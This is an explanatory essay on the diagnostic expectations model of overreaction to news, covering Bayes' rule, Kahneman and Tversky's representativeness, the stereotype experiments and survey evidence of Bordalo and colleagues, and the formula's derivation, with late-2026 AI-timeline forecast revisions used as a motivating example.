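# Diagnostic expectations and overreaction to news, with a test on AI capability demonstrations

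## What it means to overreact to news

Diagnostic expectations is a model of belief from behavioural economics in which people who hear news give too much weight to the outcomes it has made more likely. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2017), in *Diagnostic Expectations and Credit Cycles*, used it to explain why credit markets grow too confident in good times and too fearful in bad ones. They built it on an idea about probability judgment that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky put forward in the early 1970s. If the model is right, people overreact to news by revising their forecasts in the right direction but by more than the news warrants. It is much harder to show that someone has done this than to claim it.

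In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they had changed their forecasts in response to estimates from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR had estimated that the AI developer Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It also guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The forecasts were for the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only automated researchers than only the best human ones. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. By 10 November, all of them thought it likely to happen in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

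In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the forecasts had moved in the right direction, but he put the chance for 2027 below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. He also thought many of the new forecasts looked like late corrections by people who should have updated months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace. Both complaints can be true, even of the same person. To tell which applies, we need a standard for how far a forecast should move.

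### How far a forecast should move

Bayes' rule supplies the standard. In its odds form it is one multiplication:

odds after the news = odds before the news × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting this news if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the hypothesis is false. Kahneman and Tversky (1972), in *Subjective Probability*, describe a laboratory task with two bags of poker chips, one with 80% red chips and 20% blue, the other with the proportions reversed. The experimenter picks a bag at random, so the odds that it is the mostly red one start out even, and then draws a chip from it. A red chip has probability 0.8 if the bag is mostly red and 0.2 if it is mostly blue, so drawing one gives a likelihood ratio of 4. The odds become 4 to 1, and the probability that the bag is mostly red rises from 50% to 80%. Someone who answers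 95% has overreacted and someone who answers 60% has underreacted, though both moved in the right direction.

Suppose the experimenter puts the chip back and draws another red one. The odds are now 16 to 1, or about 94%. Someone who missed the first draw and learns of it only when they see the second chip might jump from 50% to 94%. That jump is about three times the rise from 80% to 94% that the second chip alone warrants, but 94% is still the correct estimate. This is Mowshowitz's point about late repairs, and it is why the size of a jump alone can't show whether someone overreacted.

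Nobody can compute the likelihood ratio for METR's estimate as they can for the bags of chips. Two careful people could differ by a factor of five on how much more probable that estimate was in a world where the superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 than in a world where it doesn't, and neither could prove the other wrong. So economists who study overreaction mostly collect long records of forecasts and look for patterns that correct use of Bayes' rule would not produce, rather than trying to judge single revisions.

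A forecast revision is the change in a forecast of the same outcome between two dates. A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast. The rational forecast uses all available information correctly, by Bayes' rule, and its most useful property is that nobody can say in advance which way it will move. Before the first draw, the chip forecaster knows that he will soon be at either 80% or 20%, with equal chances, and the average of the two is his current forecast of 50%. If he expected to be at 60% after the draw, he should be at 60% now. Rational forecast errors are unpredictable for the same reason, since a forecaster who could foresee that his forecasts were too high would lower them. As Bordalo and colleagues note, past data should predict neither the errors nor the revisions of a rational forecaster who also knows the process generating the data. Someone who is still learning how the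 process works can make systematic errors for a while without misusing any evidence.

### The traces that overreaction leaves

The simplest process that economists use for this purpose is a single line:

next value = persistence × current value + random shock

Persistence, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of today's value that carries over, on average, to the next period. The shock is the part of each period's value that nobody could have foreseen. Imagine a company whose profit growth, measured as a distance from its long-run average, has a persistence of 0.5. Growth has been at zero, and this year it is +4. The rational forecast is +2 for next year and +1 for the year after. An analyst who overreacts by, say, 50% forecasts +3 and +1.5.

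Suppose next year's shock is zero, its average value. Growth is then +2, and the analyst's forecast error is 2 minus 3, or −1. Over many such episodes, growth will tend to fall short of his forecast after he revises it upward and exceed it after he revises it downward, which is one sign of overreaction.

Overreaction also shows in the analyst's next forecast. He had forecast +1.5 for the second year, and with the excitement gone he now forecasts +1. This is a reversal, the later and predictable correction of an earlier overreaction. No bad news caused it. The analyst may feel that +2 was bad news because he had expected +3, but a forecaster who had read the original jump correctly learned nothing from it and left her forecast unchanged. Bordalo and colleagues use such reversals to explain how a credit crisis can come in good times, without any worsening in the underlying economy. When a run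 of good news ends, the optimism that depended on it fades.

The remaining sign is that forecasts move around too much. Our analyst responds to each surprise 50% more strongly than he should. With a long enough record, we can detect this without knowing anything about his reasoning. A rational forecast can't vary more than the outcome, because the outcome equals the forecast plus an error unrelated to it. For this company the limit is even lower, because rational forecasts of next year's growth should have only half the spread of growth itself.

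The fall in growth from +4 to +2 is not a reversal in this sense, because growth's persistence is below 1 and the rational forecaster expected the fall. Similarly, in real markets, Bordalo and colleagues point out that a lending boom can be followed by a slump even when forecasters are perfectly rational, as long as economic conditions tend to return to normal. But rational forecasters can't produce a record in which their own errors and revisions are predictable.

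Underreaction produces the opposite pattern. After an upward revision, outcomes beat the forecast, and further upward revisions follow as the forecaster slowly catches up. If Mowshowitz is right that people had been failing to update, this pattern should appear.

Testing for overreaction requires many forecasts, because one wrong forecast proves nothing. The rational forecaster in the example is wrong every year, by the amount of the shock. In the bag game, someone who correctly answers 80% will still see the other bag opened one time in five. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open for over 150 years, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked that one week earlier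 forecasters had still put it at 2035. That nine-year miss may reflect a gross failure to take in the news about AI, but it doesn't prove one, because a forecast centred on 2035 can leave a chance of several percent for the current year, and events that unlikely do happen. People also talk about this forecast because of how it turned out, and picking cases by their outcomes will make any group of forecasters look foolish.

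A hundred forecasters who all missed the same proof are closer to one observation than to a hundred, because they share one surprise. A useful test sorts forecasts by something known when people made them, such as the size and direction of the latest revision, and averages the errors over many separate episodes. If the average error after upward revisions is reliably below zero, bad luck is no longer a good explanation.

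### Representativeness

Diagnostic expectations explains overreaction in forecasts through what Kahneman and Tversky called representativeness. In *Subjective Probability* they proposed that people judge an event probable to the degree that it resembles the population it comes from and shows the salient features of the process that produces it. They told students that in 72 families of six children the births had come in the order girl, boy, girl, boy, boy, girl, and asked how many families had the order boy, girl, boy, boy, boy, boy. The two orders are about equally likely, yet 75 of 92 students thought the second one rarer, and the median guess was 30. On their account, students judged it rarer because five boys and one girl don't resemble the population.

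Judging by resemblance can also lead to underreaction. In another experiment, Kahneman and Tversky described two decks of cards to students, one with five-sixths of its cards marked X and the other with one-sixth. They said that a sample of 12 cards from one of the decks contained eight Xs and four Os. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the sample came from the X-heavy deck are 625 to 1, a probability of 99.8%. The students' median answer was about 70%, a severe underreaction. They gave about the same answer for a sample of four Xs and two Os and for one of 40 and 20, so they were using the proportion of Xs and ignoring the sample size. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that a person who weighs evidence this way "is not Bayesian at all", rather than a cautious Bayesian.

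The economists took up a narrower version from Tversky and Kahneman's (1983) *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, which defines an attribute as representative of a class if it is "very diagnostic", meaning that it is much more frequent in that class than in a relevant comparison class. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of people which was more representative of a Hollywood actress, being divorced more than four times or voting Democratic, and 65% chose the divorces. They asked a different group which kind of actress was more common, and 83% chose the Democrats. Frequent divorce is the more representative trait, despite being less common, because in the stereotype it sets actresses apart from other women.

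Tversky and Kahneman offered this definition as one of several ways in which representativeness differs from frequency, and in 1972 they had said that no general definition was available. Bordalo and colleagues treat it as *the* definition. This lets them write representativeness as a ratio of two frequencies, but it leaves out cases like the birth orders, where people don't seem to be using a comparison class. The actress question also doesn't show anyone making a mistake, since people knew that the Democrats were more numerous. The error arises when people judge probability by representativeness, and the evidence for that comes from elsewhere in the same work. Given a sketch of Linda, a bright and outspoken former student activist, the great majority ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller", which is impossible, since every feminist bank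 teller is a bank teller.

In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1972) found that people who predict by representativeness pay little or no regard to the prior probability of outcomes, which enters the odds form of Bayes' rule as the prior odds. Bordalo and colleagues give the example of doctors who overestimate the chance of disease after a positive test. Suppose one person in 100 has the disease, and the test flags every sick person and 5% of healthy ones. The likelihood ratio is 20 and the prior odds are 1 to 99, so the odds after a positive result are 20 to 99, or a probability of about 17%. Sickness is highly representative of a positive result because it is far more common among people who test positive than among those who test negative, but it is still improbable. To apply this idea to economic forecasts, Bordalo and colleagues use a comparison with the past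 instead of with another group. The forecaster compares what is likely given today's news with what was likely before it, and overweights the outcomes whose likelihood has risen most. Their forecasting formula includes a parameter for the strength of this overweighting.

Representativeness is easy to confuse with a second habit the same psychologists described. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people also judge how frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works, because common things are easier to recall, but it fails when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall. For each of five consonants, including K, most of their 152 subjects thought that it appears more often as the first letter of a word than as the third. All five are more common in third place, but it is easier to search memory for words by their first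 letter.

Availability and representativeness predict different reactions to news that is vivid but uninformative. A film about a plane crash, for example, can make crashes easier to imagine without changing their probability. Availability predicts that people will now think crashes more likely. Representativeness, in the 1983 sense, predicts no distortion, because nothing has become more probable than it was. Most striking news is both vivid and informative, and in those cases the two predict much the same thing, so it may not be possible to separate them using a record of forecasts. The economists' own account makes them even harder to distinguish. In the version that Bordalo and colleagues build on, representative outcomes get too much weight because they are easier to recall, but ease of recall depends on how much more frequent an outcome is than in the comparison, rather than on how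 common or vivid it is.

So the first question is whether people exaggerate real news. The second is whether they do so because they overweight the outcomes that the news has made more likely. Evidence that people exaggerate news is not yet evidence for this explanation.

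## How stereotypes exaggerate real differences between groups

The economists developed their explanation by studying stereotypes before they applied it to forecasts. Groups are easier to study than news because researchers can often count how many members of a group have a trait and compare that with what people believe, but they can't observe how likely a company was to grow by 4%.

Red hair is more common among the Irish than elsewhere, but only one Irish person in ten has it, so someone who thinks of the Irish as red-haired is exaggerating a real difference. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, describe such beliefs as containing a kernel of truth. They contrast this view with two others. Economists had usually modelled stereotypes as correct group averages that people apply to individuals, which can't explain the many stereotypes that are inaccurate. A sociological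 tradition treated stereotypes as false and derogatory products of prejudice, which doesn't fit beliefs like "the Dutch are tall".

### Traits that come to mind first

The explanation starts with memory. Gennaioli and Shleifer (2010), in *What Comes to Mind*, assumed that people can hold only a few possibilities in mind when they judge a question, and that the most representative ones arrive first. They measured representativeness by how well a possibility predicts the hypothesis under judgment. Bordalo and colleagues restated it as a ratio of two frequencies:

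representativeness of a trait = share of the group with the trait ÷ share of the comparison group with the trait

The two measures rank traits in the same order. The more common red hair is among the Irish relative to other people, the more strongly red hair suggests that a person is Irish. Because the measure is a ratio, rare traits can score very high. A trait found in 11% of the group and 1% of the comparison group scores 11, while one found in 60% and 50% scores only 1.2, although both gaps are 10 percentage points.

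On this account, people have the right information in memory but retrieve it unevenly. When faced with a hard question, "What is the distribution of hair colour among the Irish?", they start from the answer to an easier one, "Which hair colour distinguishes the Irish?" Red comes to mind at once, and they anchor their estimate on it. Bordalo and colleagues distinguish this from confusing the share of Irish people who have red hair with the share of red-haired people who are Irish. The second share is very small because the Irish are a tiny part of the world's population, so anyone who confused the two would underestimate how many Irish people have red hair, whereas the stereotype leads people to overestimate it.

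The simplest way to put numbers on the distortion is to multiply each true share by its representativeness, raised to a power θ (theta):

believed share = true share × representativeness^θ, rescaled so that all the shares add up to 100%

When θ is 0, the belief is accurate, and a larger θ puts more weight on the traits that set the group apart. The paper on credit cycles by Bordalo and colleagues gives figures for hair colour, which are accurate for red hair and approximate for the rest. With θ = 1, these figures give the following results.

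| Hair colour | Irish | World | Representativeness | Irish share × representativeness | Believed Irish share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 10% | 1% | 10 | 1.00 | 41% |
| Blond or light brown | 40% | 14% | 2.86 | 1.14 | 47% |
| Dark brown | 50% | 85% | 0.59 | 0.29 | 12% |

The believed share of red hair is four times the true share, while that of dark hair falls from half of the population to an eighth. Light hair gains a little because it is also more common among the Irish than elsewhere. This differs slightly from the paper's description, in which the person discounts both light and dark hair. The formula gives that result only when θ is above about 1.35. At θ = 2, the believed share of red hair is 74% and that of light hair drops to 24%.

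Other weighting rules are possible. Under the most extreme one, people remember only the most representative trait, so they think every Irish person has red hair. Most of the results in *Stereotypes* hold for any rule that gives more weight to more representative traits, but the predicted size of an error depends on the specific rule.

### A positive medical test

The same reasoning applies to evidence that sorts people into groups. Bordalo and colleagues consider a disease that 5% of people have and a test that flags 90% of the sick and 5% of the healthy. Of 2,000 people, 100 are sick and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 95 of the 1,900 healthy people. So 90 of the 185 people who test positive, or about 49%, are sick.

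We can now treat the people who tested positive as the group and compare them with everyone before the test. Sickness is 9.7 times as common among those who tested positive (49% against 5%), while health is about half as common (51% against 95%). With θ = 1, the formula raises the judged probability of sickness from the correct 49% to 94%.

In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the odds of sickness before the test are 1 to 19 and the likelihood ratio is 18, so the correct odds afterwards are 18 to 19. The distorted formula multiplies by 18 twice, which gives odds of 324 to 19, as if the doctor had seen two independent positive tests instead of one.

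The 94% figure depends on comparing a positive result with no test at all. Bordalo and colleagues instead compare a positive result with a negative one. Sickness is 88 times as common among people who test positive as among those who test negative, so the same formula gives 99%.

People also overreact to a negative result. It should lower their estimate of the chance of sickness from 5% to about 0.6%, but with "no test" as the comparison and θ = 1, their estimate falls to about 0.06%. This error is proportionally large but rarely matters, since nearly everyone with a negative result is healthy.

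A simpler explanation of the doctor's mistake is that he ignores how rare the disease is. If he treats sickness and health as equally likely before the test, he will put the chance of sickness after a positive result at 18 in 19, or 95%. With these numbers, only a negative test can distinguish the two explanations. The doctor who ignores prevalence will put the chance of sickness at about 10% after a negative result, which is higher than the 5% that was correct before the test, so a reassuring result makes him more worried. This can't happen in the model of Bordalo and colleagues, in which people's beliefs always move in the direction of the evidence. They thought their prediction fitted introspection better, but they knew of no experiment that had tested it.

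### The direction and size of the errors

Bordalo and colleagues proved that stereotypes get the direction of a difference between groups right if one group is increasingly overrepresented at higher values of the trait. If the trait is income, that group's most representative members are its highest earners. People who overweight them will overestimate the group's average income, and they will likewise underestimate the other group's. They will therefore rank the groups correctly but exaggerate the gap. A similar result holds for groups that have the same average but differ in spread. If one group has more members at both extremes, people will get its average right but overestimate how much its members vary.

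The condition matters because a group can have a slightly lower average and still have more members at the very top. People who overweight the top can then wrongly conclude that this group has the higher average. So the kernel of truth result applies to groups that differ in a regular way, and doesn't follow from representativeness alone.

Large errors tend to occur when two groups are mostly alike and differ mainly in a rare trait. An earlier version of *Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2014) illustrates this with the belief that Florida's residents are elderly. People aged 65 and over made up 18.2% of Florida's population and 13.7% of the whole country's, which makes them the most representative age group for Florida. But more than three times as many Floridians, 61.1%, were between 19 and 64. Someone who thinks only of the most representative age group will badly misjudge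 the state's population. When groups are very different, the distinctive trait is usually also common, as with blond hair among Swedes, so the stereotype causes smaller errors.

Similarity between two populations isn't enough to produce a large error, though. With the θ formula and θ = 1, the believed share of elderly Floridians rises only from 18% to 24%, because old age is only 1.33 times as common in Florida as in the country as a whole. If the two populations were identical, every ratio would be 1 and there would be no error. For the error to be large, either people must forget the less representative traits almost completely, or the rare trait must be many times more common in the group than in the comparison population, as with red hair.

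Gennaioli and Shleifer use an anecdote about George McGovern, a senator from South Dakota, to show how much harm forgetting can do. While courting Jewish voters in New York in 1972, McGovern ordered a kosher hot dog and a glass of milk, a combination that Jewish dietary law forbids. A voter who had given him a 50% chance of being qualified for office should lower that only to about 45%, because in the economists' invented figures 95% of candidates don't know the dietary rules, whether or not they are qualified. But suppose the voter can picture only a typical qualified candidate, who knows Jewish customs (2.4% of cases), and a typical unqualified one, who doesn't (52%). He then puts the chance that McGovern is qualified at 4%, because he has forgotten the 43% of cases in which a qualified candidate doesn't know the rules.

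The same shortcut works well when the blunder is informative. In a second set of invented figures, the candidate makes a mistake about Israel's history that few qualified candidates would make. The correct probability is 17.5%, and the voter who thinks in types estimates 16%.

The comparison group can change the stereotype even when the group itself stays the same. Bordalo and colleagues suggest that people who compare the Irish with the Scots, who have a similar share of redheads, will think of the Irish as Catholic instead of red-haired. If the two nations had the same hair colours, the exaggeration of red hair would disappear. College athletes may seem weak students compared with other students, and not very strong compared with professional athletes. The question people are asked often determines the comparison. Bordalo and colleagues admit that they have no theory of what determines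 it otherwise, and Kahneman and Tversky had already said that representativeness had no general definition. Anyone who applies the model therefore has some freedom to choose a comparison that fits.

### Experiments that change only the comparison

In a laboratory the experimenter can remove that freedom by fixing the comparison group in advance. Bordalo and colleagues showed participants 25 cartoon girls next to 25 cartoon boys for 15 seconds, long enough to notice differences between the groups but too short to memorise them. Thirteen of the girls wore purple T-shirts and 12 wore green. In the control condition the boys wore the same colours in the same numbers. In the treatment condition 12 boys wore blue instead of green. Purple was still the most common colour in both groups, but green now appeared only among the girls and blue only among the boys. Other participants saw the colours in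 different roles, so the results don't depend on anything special about green. After some unrelated questions, the experimenters asked about the shirts and paid for accurate answers.

The 301 participants named the less common colour as the most common one in 35% of cases in the control condition and 46% in the treatment condition. If the comparison group made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about 1% of the time (p = .01). In both conditions, there was one more shirt of the more common colour than of the less common one. On average, participants in the control condition thought there were 0.54 more, while those in the treatment condition thought there were 0.72 fewer.

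This is good evidence that the comparison group affects what people report about a group, since the girls were the same in both conditions. But the effect is far smaller than the θ formula implies. No boy in the treatment condition wears green, so the representativeness of green for the girls is infinite, and with any θ above 0 participants should remember the girls as wearing only green. Their estimates moved by just one or two shirts out of 25. The experiment also can't show whether the distinctive colour came to mind more easily when participants answered, as the theory predicts, or whether they noticed it more while they were looking.

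The T-shirts were the last of four designs that used traits with no natural order, such as colours and shapes. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues report all four, including the failures, in the online appendix to *Stereotypes*. The first was flawed because the treatment group contained 13 red triangles and the control group only 4, so, unsurprisingly, more people named the triangle as the most common red shape. The second removed this flaw, but in a laboratory at Stanford 27% of participants in the treatment condition named the less common shape, compared with 33% in the control condition, the opposite of the predicted effect.

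The researchers then simplified the materials, first to vehicles and then to T-shirts. Redesigning an experiment until it works can make luck look like an effect, so the pooled result is more trustworthy than the T-shirt result alone. Across all four designs, with 741 participants in six samples, people were 9.3 percentage points more likely to name the less common trait when it was representative (p = .002). Five of the six samples showed an effect in the predicted direction. The pool includes the flawed first design, but that design doesn't explain the result, because its effect was below average, at 5.6 points.

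The evidence is weaker for traits that lie on a scale. This is a problem for the theory of forecasts, because forecasters mostly predict amounts and dates. In one of the two designs, participants saw chocolate and strawberry ice cream cones with one to five scoops. In the treatment condition, only the chocolate group had five-scoop cones, although its cones averaged fewer scoops. If people overweight what is distinctive about a group, the treatment should lead more of them to think that the chocolate cones had the higher average. The other design was similar but used rectangles of different heights. Across both designs, with 402 participants, people were again 9.3 percentage points more likely to make the predicted mistake, but this time the difference was just short of conventional significance (p = .062). Only three of the five samples went in the predicted direction.

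That average also combines two different results. Among workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, the effect was 25 points. In the laboratories it was −3.1 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Bordalo and colleagues offer what they call a speculative explanation, that students in a laboratory found the question suspiciously easy and feared a trick. When they added questions about risk to disguise the purpose of the study, the laboratory result moved in the predicted direction, with 51% choosing chocolate in the control condition and 56% in the treatment condition, but a difference of that size could easily be chance.

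Participants' bets did not reflect the mistaken belief either. The treatment made them slightly less likely to bet on the group with the distinctive tall members, and in the Stanford laboratory the share choosing it fell from 67% to 27%. Attitudes to risk may partly explain this. When the researchers described the ice cream bets to other people as abstract gambles, those people were less likely to choose the chocolate bet over the treatment alternative than over the control alternative.

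### Beliefs about liberals and conservatives

Bordalo and colleagues then turned to social groups, using two surveys that recorded both Americans' own political views and what they believed others thought. In the first, 1,174 liberals and 500 conservatives answered 45 moral questions on a six-point scale. For each question, one random subset gave their own position, another guessed a typical liberal's, and a third guessed a typical conservative's. The second was a national election survey with more than 20,000 respondents between 1964 and 2012. It covered 10 political issues on a seven-point scale, each in more than one year, for a total of 66 combinations of issue and year. Together the surveys provide 111 comparisons between believed and actual positions.

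On 109 of the 111 questions, people thought that conservatives and liberals were further apart than they were. The average exaggeration was 0.62 of a step on the scale. When asked how relevant it was to right and wrong whether someone had cared for a weak or vulnerable person, conservatives gave an average answer of 4.21, but people guessed 3.15. On whether it can ever be right to kill a human being, the guess was almost exact, 2.90 against a true average of 2.99. This difference fits the model, because conservatives' most distinctive answer on killing was also their most common one, so overweighting it barely changed the guess. Their distinctive answers on caring for the weak were far from the most common one, so overweighting them changed the guess more.

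In the election survey, people placed the Democratic and Republican parties, but the researchers compared their answers with the average positions of people who called themselves liberal or conservative. If the parties stood further apart than those people did, some of the apparent exaggeration was accurate. In the moral survey, people answered questions about typical liberals and conservatives, so this problem doesn't arise. The exaggeration there was slightly larger, at 0.66 of a step compared with 0.59 in the election survey.

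Exaggeration alone doesn't show that people were making a comparison. For that, Bordalo and colleagues derived an approximate equation from their model:

believed average of a group = (1 + κ) × its true average − κ × the other group's true average

If beliefs about a group are accurate, κ (kappa) is zero and the other group's position has no effect on them. In the model κ is positive, so people believe each group is further from the other than it really is. The combined data show this pattern. If conservatives held the same average position on two issues, but liberals stood one step further to the right on the second, people would place conservatives 0.58 of a step further to the *left* on the second issue. The corresponding shift in beliefs about liberals was 0.25 of a step. The effect was statistically reliable and in the predicted direction in five of six analyses, which covered beliefs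 about each group in each survey and in both surveys combined.

The estimates fit the equation less well in size than in sign, because beliefs about both groups moved less with the groups' real positions than it implies. If κ is 0.58, beliefs about conservatives should move by 1.58 steps for every step that conservatives move, but the estimate is 0.96. For liberals, the equation implies 1.25 steps and the estimate is 0.73. One shouldn't expect a close match, since the equation is an approximation for groups that hardly differ.

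Representativeness also predicted the errors. For each issue, the researchers measured how much more common the most conservative positions were among conservatives than among liberals. When this ratio was larger, people placed conservatives further right and liberals further left, even after the researchers controlled for how common the extreme positions were. This is evidence against the idea that people simply overweight whatever is most common.

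In the appendix they also compared the beliefs with numerical predictions from the model, assuming that people remember only some of the positions on the scale. For beliefs about conservatives in the moral survey, the best version assumed that people forget only the least representative of the six positions. It cut the average squared error to 0.27, from 0.48 under the assumption that beliefs are accurate. For liberals in the election survey the error fell further, from 0.63 to 0.28. For liberals in the moral survey the improvement was too small to be reliable, and for conservatives in the election survey assuming accurate beliefs worked better than any version of the model. So where the model helps, it does so by assuming that people neglect one or two positions, not that they see only the extremes.

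The model was also tested on a favourable subject, politics. Bordalo and colleagues' review of earlier research reports that studies of age and political stereotypes mostly find exaggeration, but that many studies of race and gender find roughly accurate beliefs, and some find that people underestimate the real differences. The race and gender findings are hard to reconcile with a theory in which people always exaggerate the differences between groups, unless people in those studies had other comparisons in mind.

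The surveys also can't show that representativeness caused the errors. That would require changing the comparison group or the true positions while leaving everything else alone, and Bordalo and colleagues point out that existing surveys contain no such change. The errors could also come from availability. If newspapers and television gave most of their attention to the most partisan conservatives and liberals, people would see extreme views more often than they occur and overestimate how common they are, without needing to compare the two groups. This could produce much the same correlations, since the positions that attract coverage are often the ones that set the groups apart. Bordalo and colleagues accept that availability shapes recall as well, and a survey that doesn't record what people have seen and heard can't separate its effect from that of representativeness.

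## The diagnostic expectations formula for forecasts

A stereotype exaggerates the difference between two groups of people. Bordalo and colleagues apply the same idea to forecasts. The group is the world after today's news, and the comparison group is the world as it would be without that news. Possible future outcomes take the place of traits such as hair colour, so the most representative outcomes are the ones whose probability the news has raised most.

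Bordalo and colleagues reason by analogy with the medical test. They compare a patient who has tested positive with an untested patient, about whom the doctor has no news, rather than with one who has tested negative.

Suppose we want to forecast an index of the economy's health, measured as a distance from its long-run average. The index follows the process from the first section, with a persistence of 0.8. It was at 0 last year, so without news it would be at 0 again this year. It is at 1 instead, so this year's shock is 1. The rational forecast for next year is 80% of 1, or 0.8. Without the news, the forecast would have been 0.

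The formula compares this year's value with what a rational forecaster would have predicted from last year's value, not with last year's value itself. If the index had been at 2 last year, a rational forecaster would have expected 1.6 this year, so a fall to 1.6 would not have been news.

### From the distorted density to the formula

A forecast of 0.8 is only the centre of a range of possible values. If the shocks follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the rational forecaster's beliefs about next year form a bell curve that peaks at 0.8. In the world without news, the same curve peaks at 0. The height of the curve at any value is its density, which shows how likely the index is to land close to that value. Bordalo and colleagues distort the density in the same way as they distorted the shares of hair colours:

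believed density = density after the news × (density after the news ÷ density without the news)^θ, rescaled so that the total probability is 100%

The formula works for any outcome and any comparison group. *The social value of overreaction to information* (2024), which applies it to traders in financial markets, attributes its popularity to how easy it is to use when outcomes follow a normal distribution or one of a few other common distributions. In *On the Identification of Diagnostic Expectations*, Guo (2026) describes the version by Bordalo and colleagues as the foundation of most research in the area.

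The table shows what happens to five possible values of next year's index when θ is 0.91, a rough estimate that Bordalo and colleagues derived from forecasts of corporate borrowing costs.

| Next year's value | Density without the news | Density after the news | Representativeness | Believed density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.2420 | 0.0790 | 0.33 | 0.0163 |
| 0 | 0.3989 | 0.2897 | 0.73 | 0.1241 |
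| 1 | 0.2420 | 0.3910 | 1.62 | 0.3470 |
| 2 | 0.0540 | 0.1942 | 3.60 | 0.3569 |
| 3 | 0.0044 | 0.0355 | 8.00 | 0.1350 |

After the news, a value near 1 is really about twice as likely as a value near 2. But the forecaster thinks 2 is slightly more likely, because the news raised its probability more. A value near 3 is still rare, but the news has made it eight times as likely as before, so the forecaster thinks it is almost four times as likely as it really is.

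For normal shocks we can work out the whole believed curve. Let x be next year's value, m the rational forecast after the news, m₀ the rational forecast without it, and σ (sigma) the standard deviation of the shocks. Apart from a constant that sets their overall height, the two curves are:

after the news: exp(−(x − m)² / 2σ²)

without the news: exp(−(x − m₀)² / 2σ²)

Here exp(y) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power y. The distorted density raises the first curve to the power 1 + θ and divides it by the second curve raised to the power θ. Exponents add when we multiply and subtract when we divide, so the believed density is proportional to:

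exp(−[(1 + θ)(x − m)² − θ(x − m₀)²] / 2σ²)

Multiplying out the squares turns the part in square brackets into:

x² − 2x × ((1 + θ)m − θm₀) + terms that don't contain x

The first square contributes 1 + θ copies of x² and the second takes θ of them away, which leaves exactly one. Now let M stand for (1 + θ)m − θm₀. The expression is the same as (x − M)², except for terms that don't contain x. Those terms only stretch or shrink the whole curve, and the rescaling to 100% undoes that. So the believed density is another normal curve, with the same spread as the rational one and its peak at M. Rearranging M gives the formula that most applications use:

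diagnostic forecast = rational forecast + θ × (rational forecast now − rational forecast before the news)

In the example, the diagnostic forecast is 0.80 + 0.91 × (0.80 − 0), or 1.53. The forecaster is right that the outlook has improved, but he thinks it has improved almost twice as much as it has. The analyst in the first section who overreacted by 50% had a θ of 0.5.

The derivation requires both curves to have the same spread. This is one reason Bordalo and colleagues compare today with a hypothetical today without news. A forecaster's actual beliefs a year ago were less certain because this year's shock was still to come, so their curve had a wider spread. Economists still dispute other comparisons of this kind, which give more complicated results.

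News can also change the spread. Suppose that this year's shock raises the rational forecast to 0.8 and also makes the future more uncertain, raising the variance of next year's value (the square of its standard deviation) by 20%. Under the distorted density, the forecaster believes that the variance has risen by 47%, and his forecast is 1.87 instead of 1.53. He exaggerates the new uncertainty as well as the good news, and the extra weight on extreme outcomes pulls his forecast further up. If the variance rose to more than 2.1 times its old value, the distorted density would grow without limit towards both extremes, and no rescaling could bring the total probability to 100%. The model would need some change to handle such news.

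Bordalo and colleagues attribute the distortion to uneven recall, as with stereotypes. The formula describes the result of that recall, and they don't think people calculate two rational forecasts and combine them. If the distribution in the forecaster's memory is wrong, perhaps because he relies on his own experience, he distorts that distribution instead of the true one. He can therefore make bad forecasts even if his θ is 0. Bordalo and colleagues treat θ as fixed, but accept that it could vary with how hard a person tries to remember.

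Bordalo and colleagues point out that the economist John Muth used the same linear form in 1961 to allow for systematic errors in otherwise rational forecasts, without deriving it from representativeness. Forecasts that fit the formula are therefore not enough to show that representativeness is the cause. Frydman and Frydman also doubt that one formula should fit every setting. They object that Kahneman and Tversky relied on assumptions specific to each experiment, which a general formula does not take into account.

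### What happens after the news

The formula also applies to forecasts further ahead. After the shock of 1, the rational forecast for two years from now is 0.64, which is 80% of 80%. Because that forecast was 0 before the news, the diagnostic forecast is 0.64 × 1.91, or 1.22.

No news arrives next year. The index falls to 0.8, as the rational forecaster expected, and her forecast for the following year is still 0.64. No outcome has become more or less likely, so none is representative, and the diagnostic forecaster also forecasts 0.64. His forecast for that year has nearly halved, from 1.22, without any bad news.

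| | Before the shock | After the shock | A year later, with no further news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the index | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Rational forecast for two years after the shock | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Diagnostic forecast for two years after the shock | 0 | 1.22 | 0.64 |

(The "before" column assumes that the previous year brought no news either.)

This reversal doesn't depend on the economy returning to its average. With a persistence of 1, a shock of 1 would raise the index permanently, and the rational forecast for every future year would be 1. The diagnostic forecast would jump to 1.91 and then drop back to 1 a year later, while the index stayed at 1.

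The forecaster can't predict his own reversal. He expects the index to be at 1.53 next year and knows that 80% of that will carry over to the year after, which gives 1.22, the forecast he already holds, so he sees no reason to change it. An observer who knows the process expects the index to be at 0.8 next year, so she can predict that his forecast for next year will turn out 0.73 too high and that he will lower his forecast for the year after by 0.58. These figures are averages, and in any one year a new shock could offset the reversal or even push his forecast further up.

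His errors still average zero over a long period. A shock of −1 would have led him to forecast −1.53, which is too low by the same amount, and good and bad shocks are equally common. The model therefore doesn't describe an optimist, and researchers who averaged all his forecast errors would not detect his overreaction.

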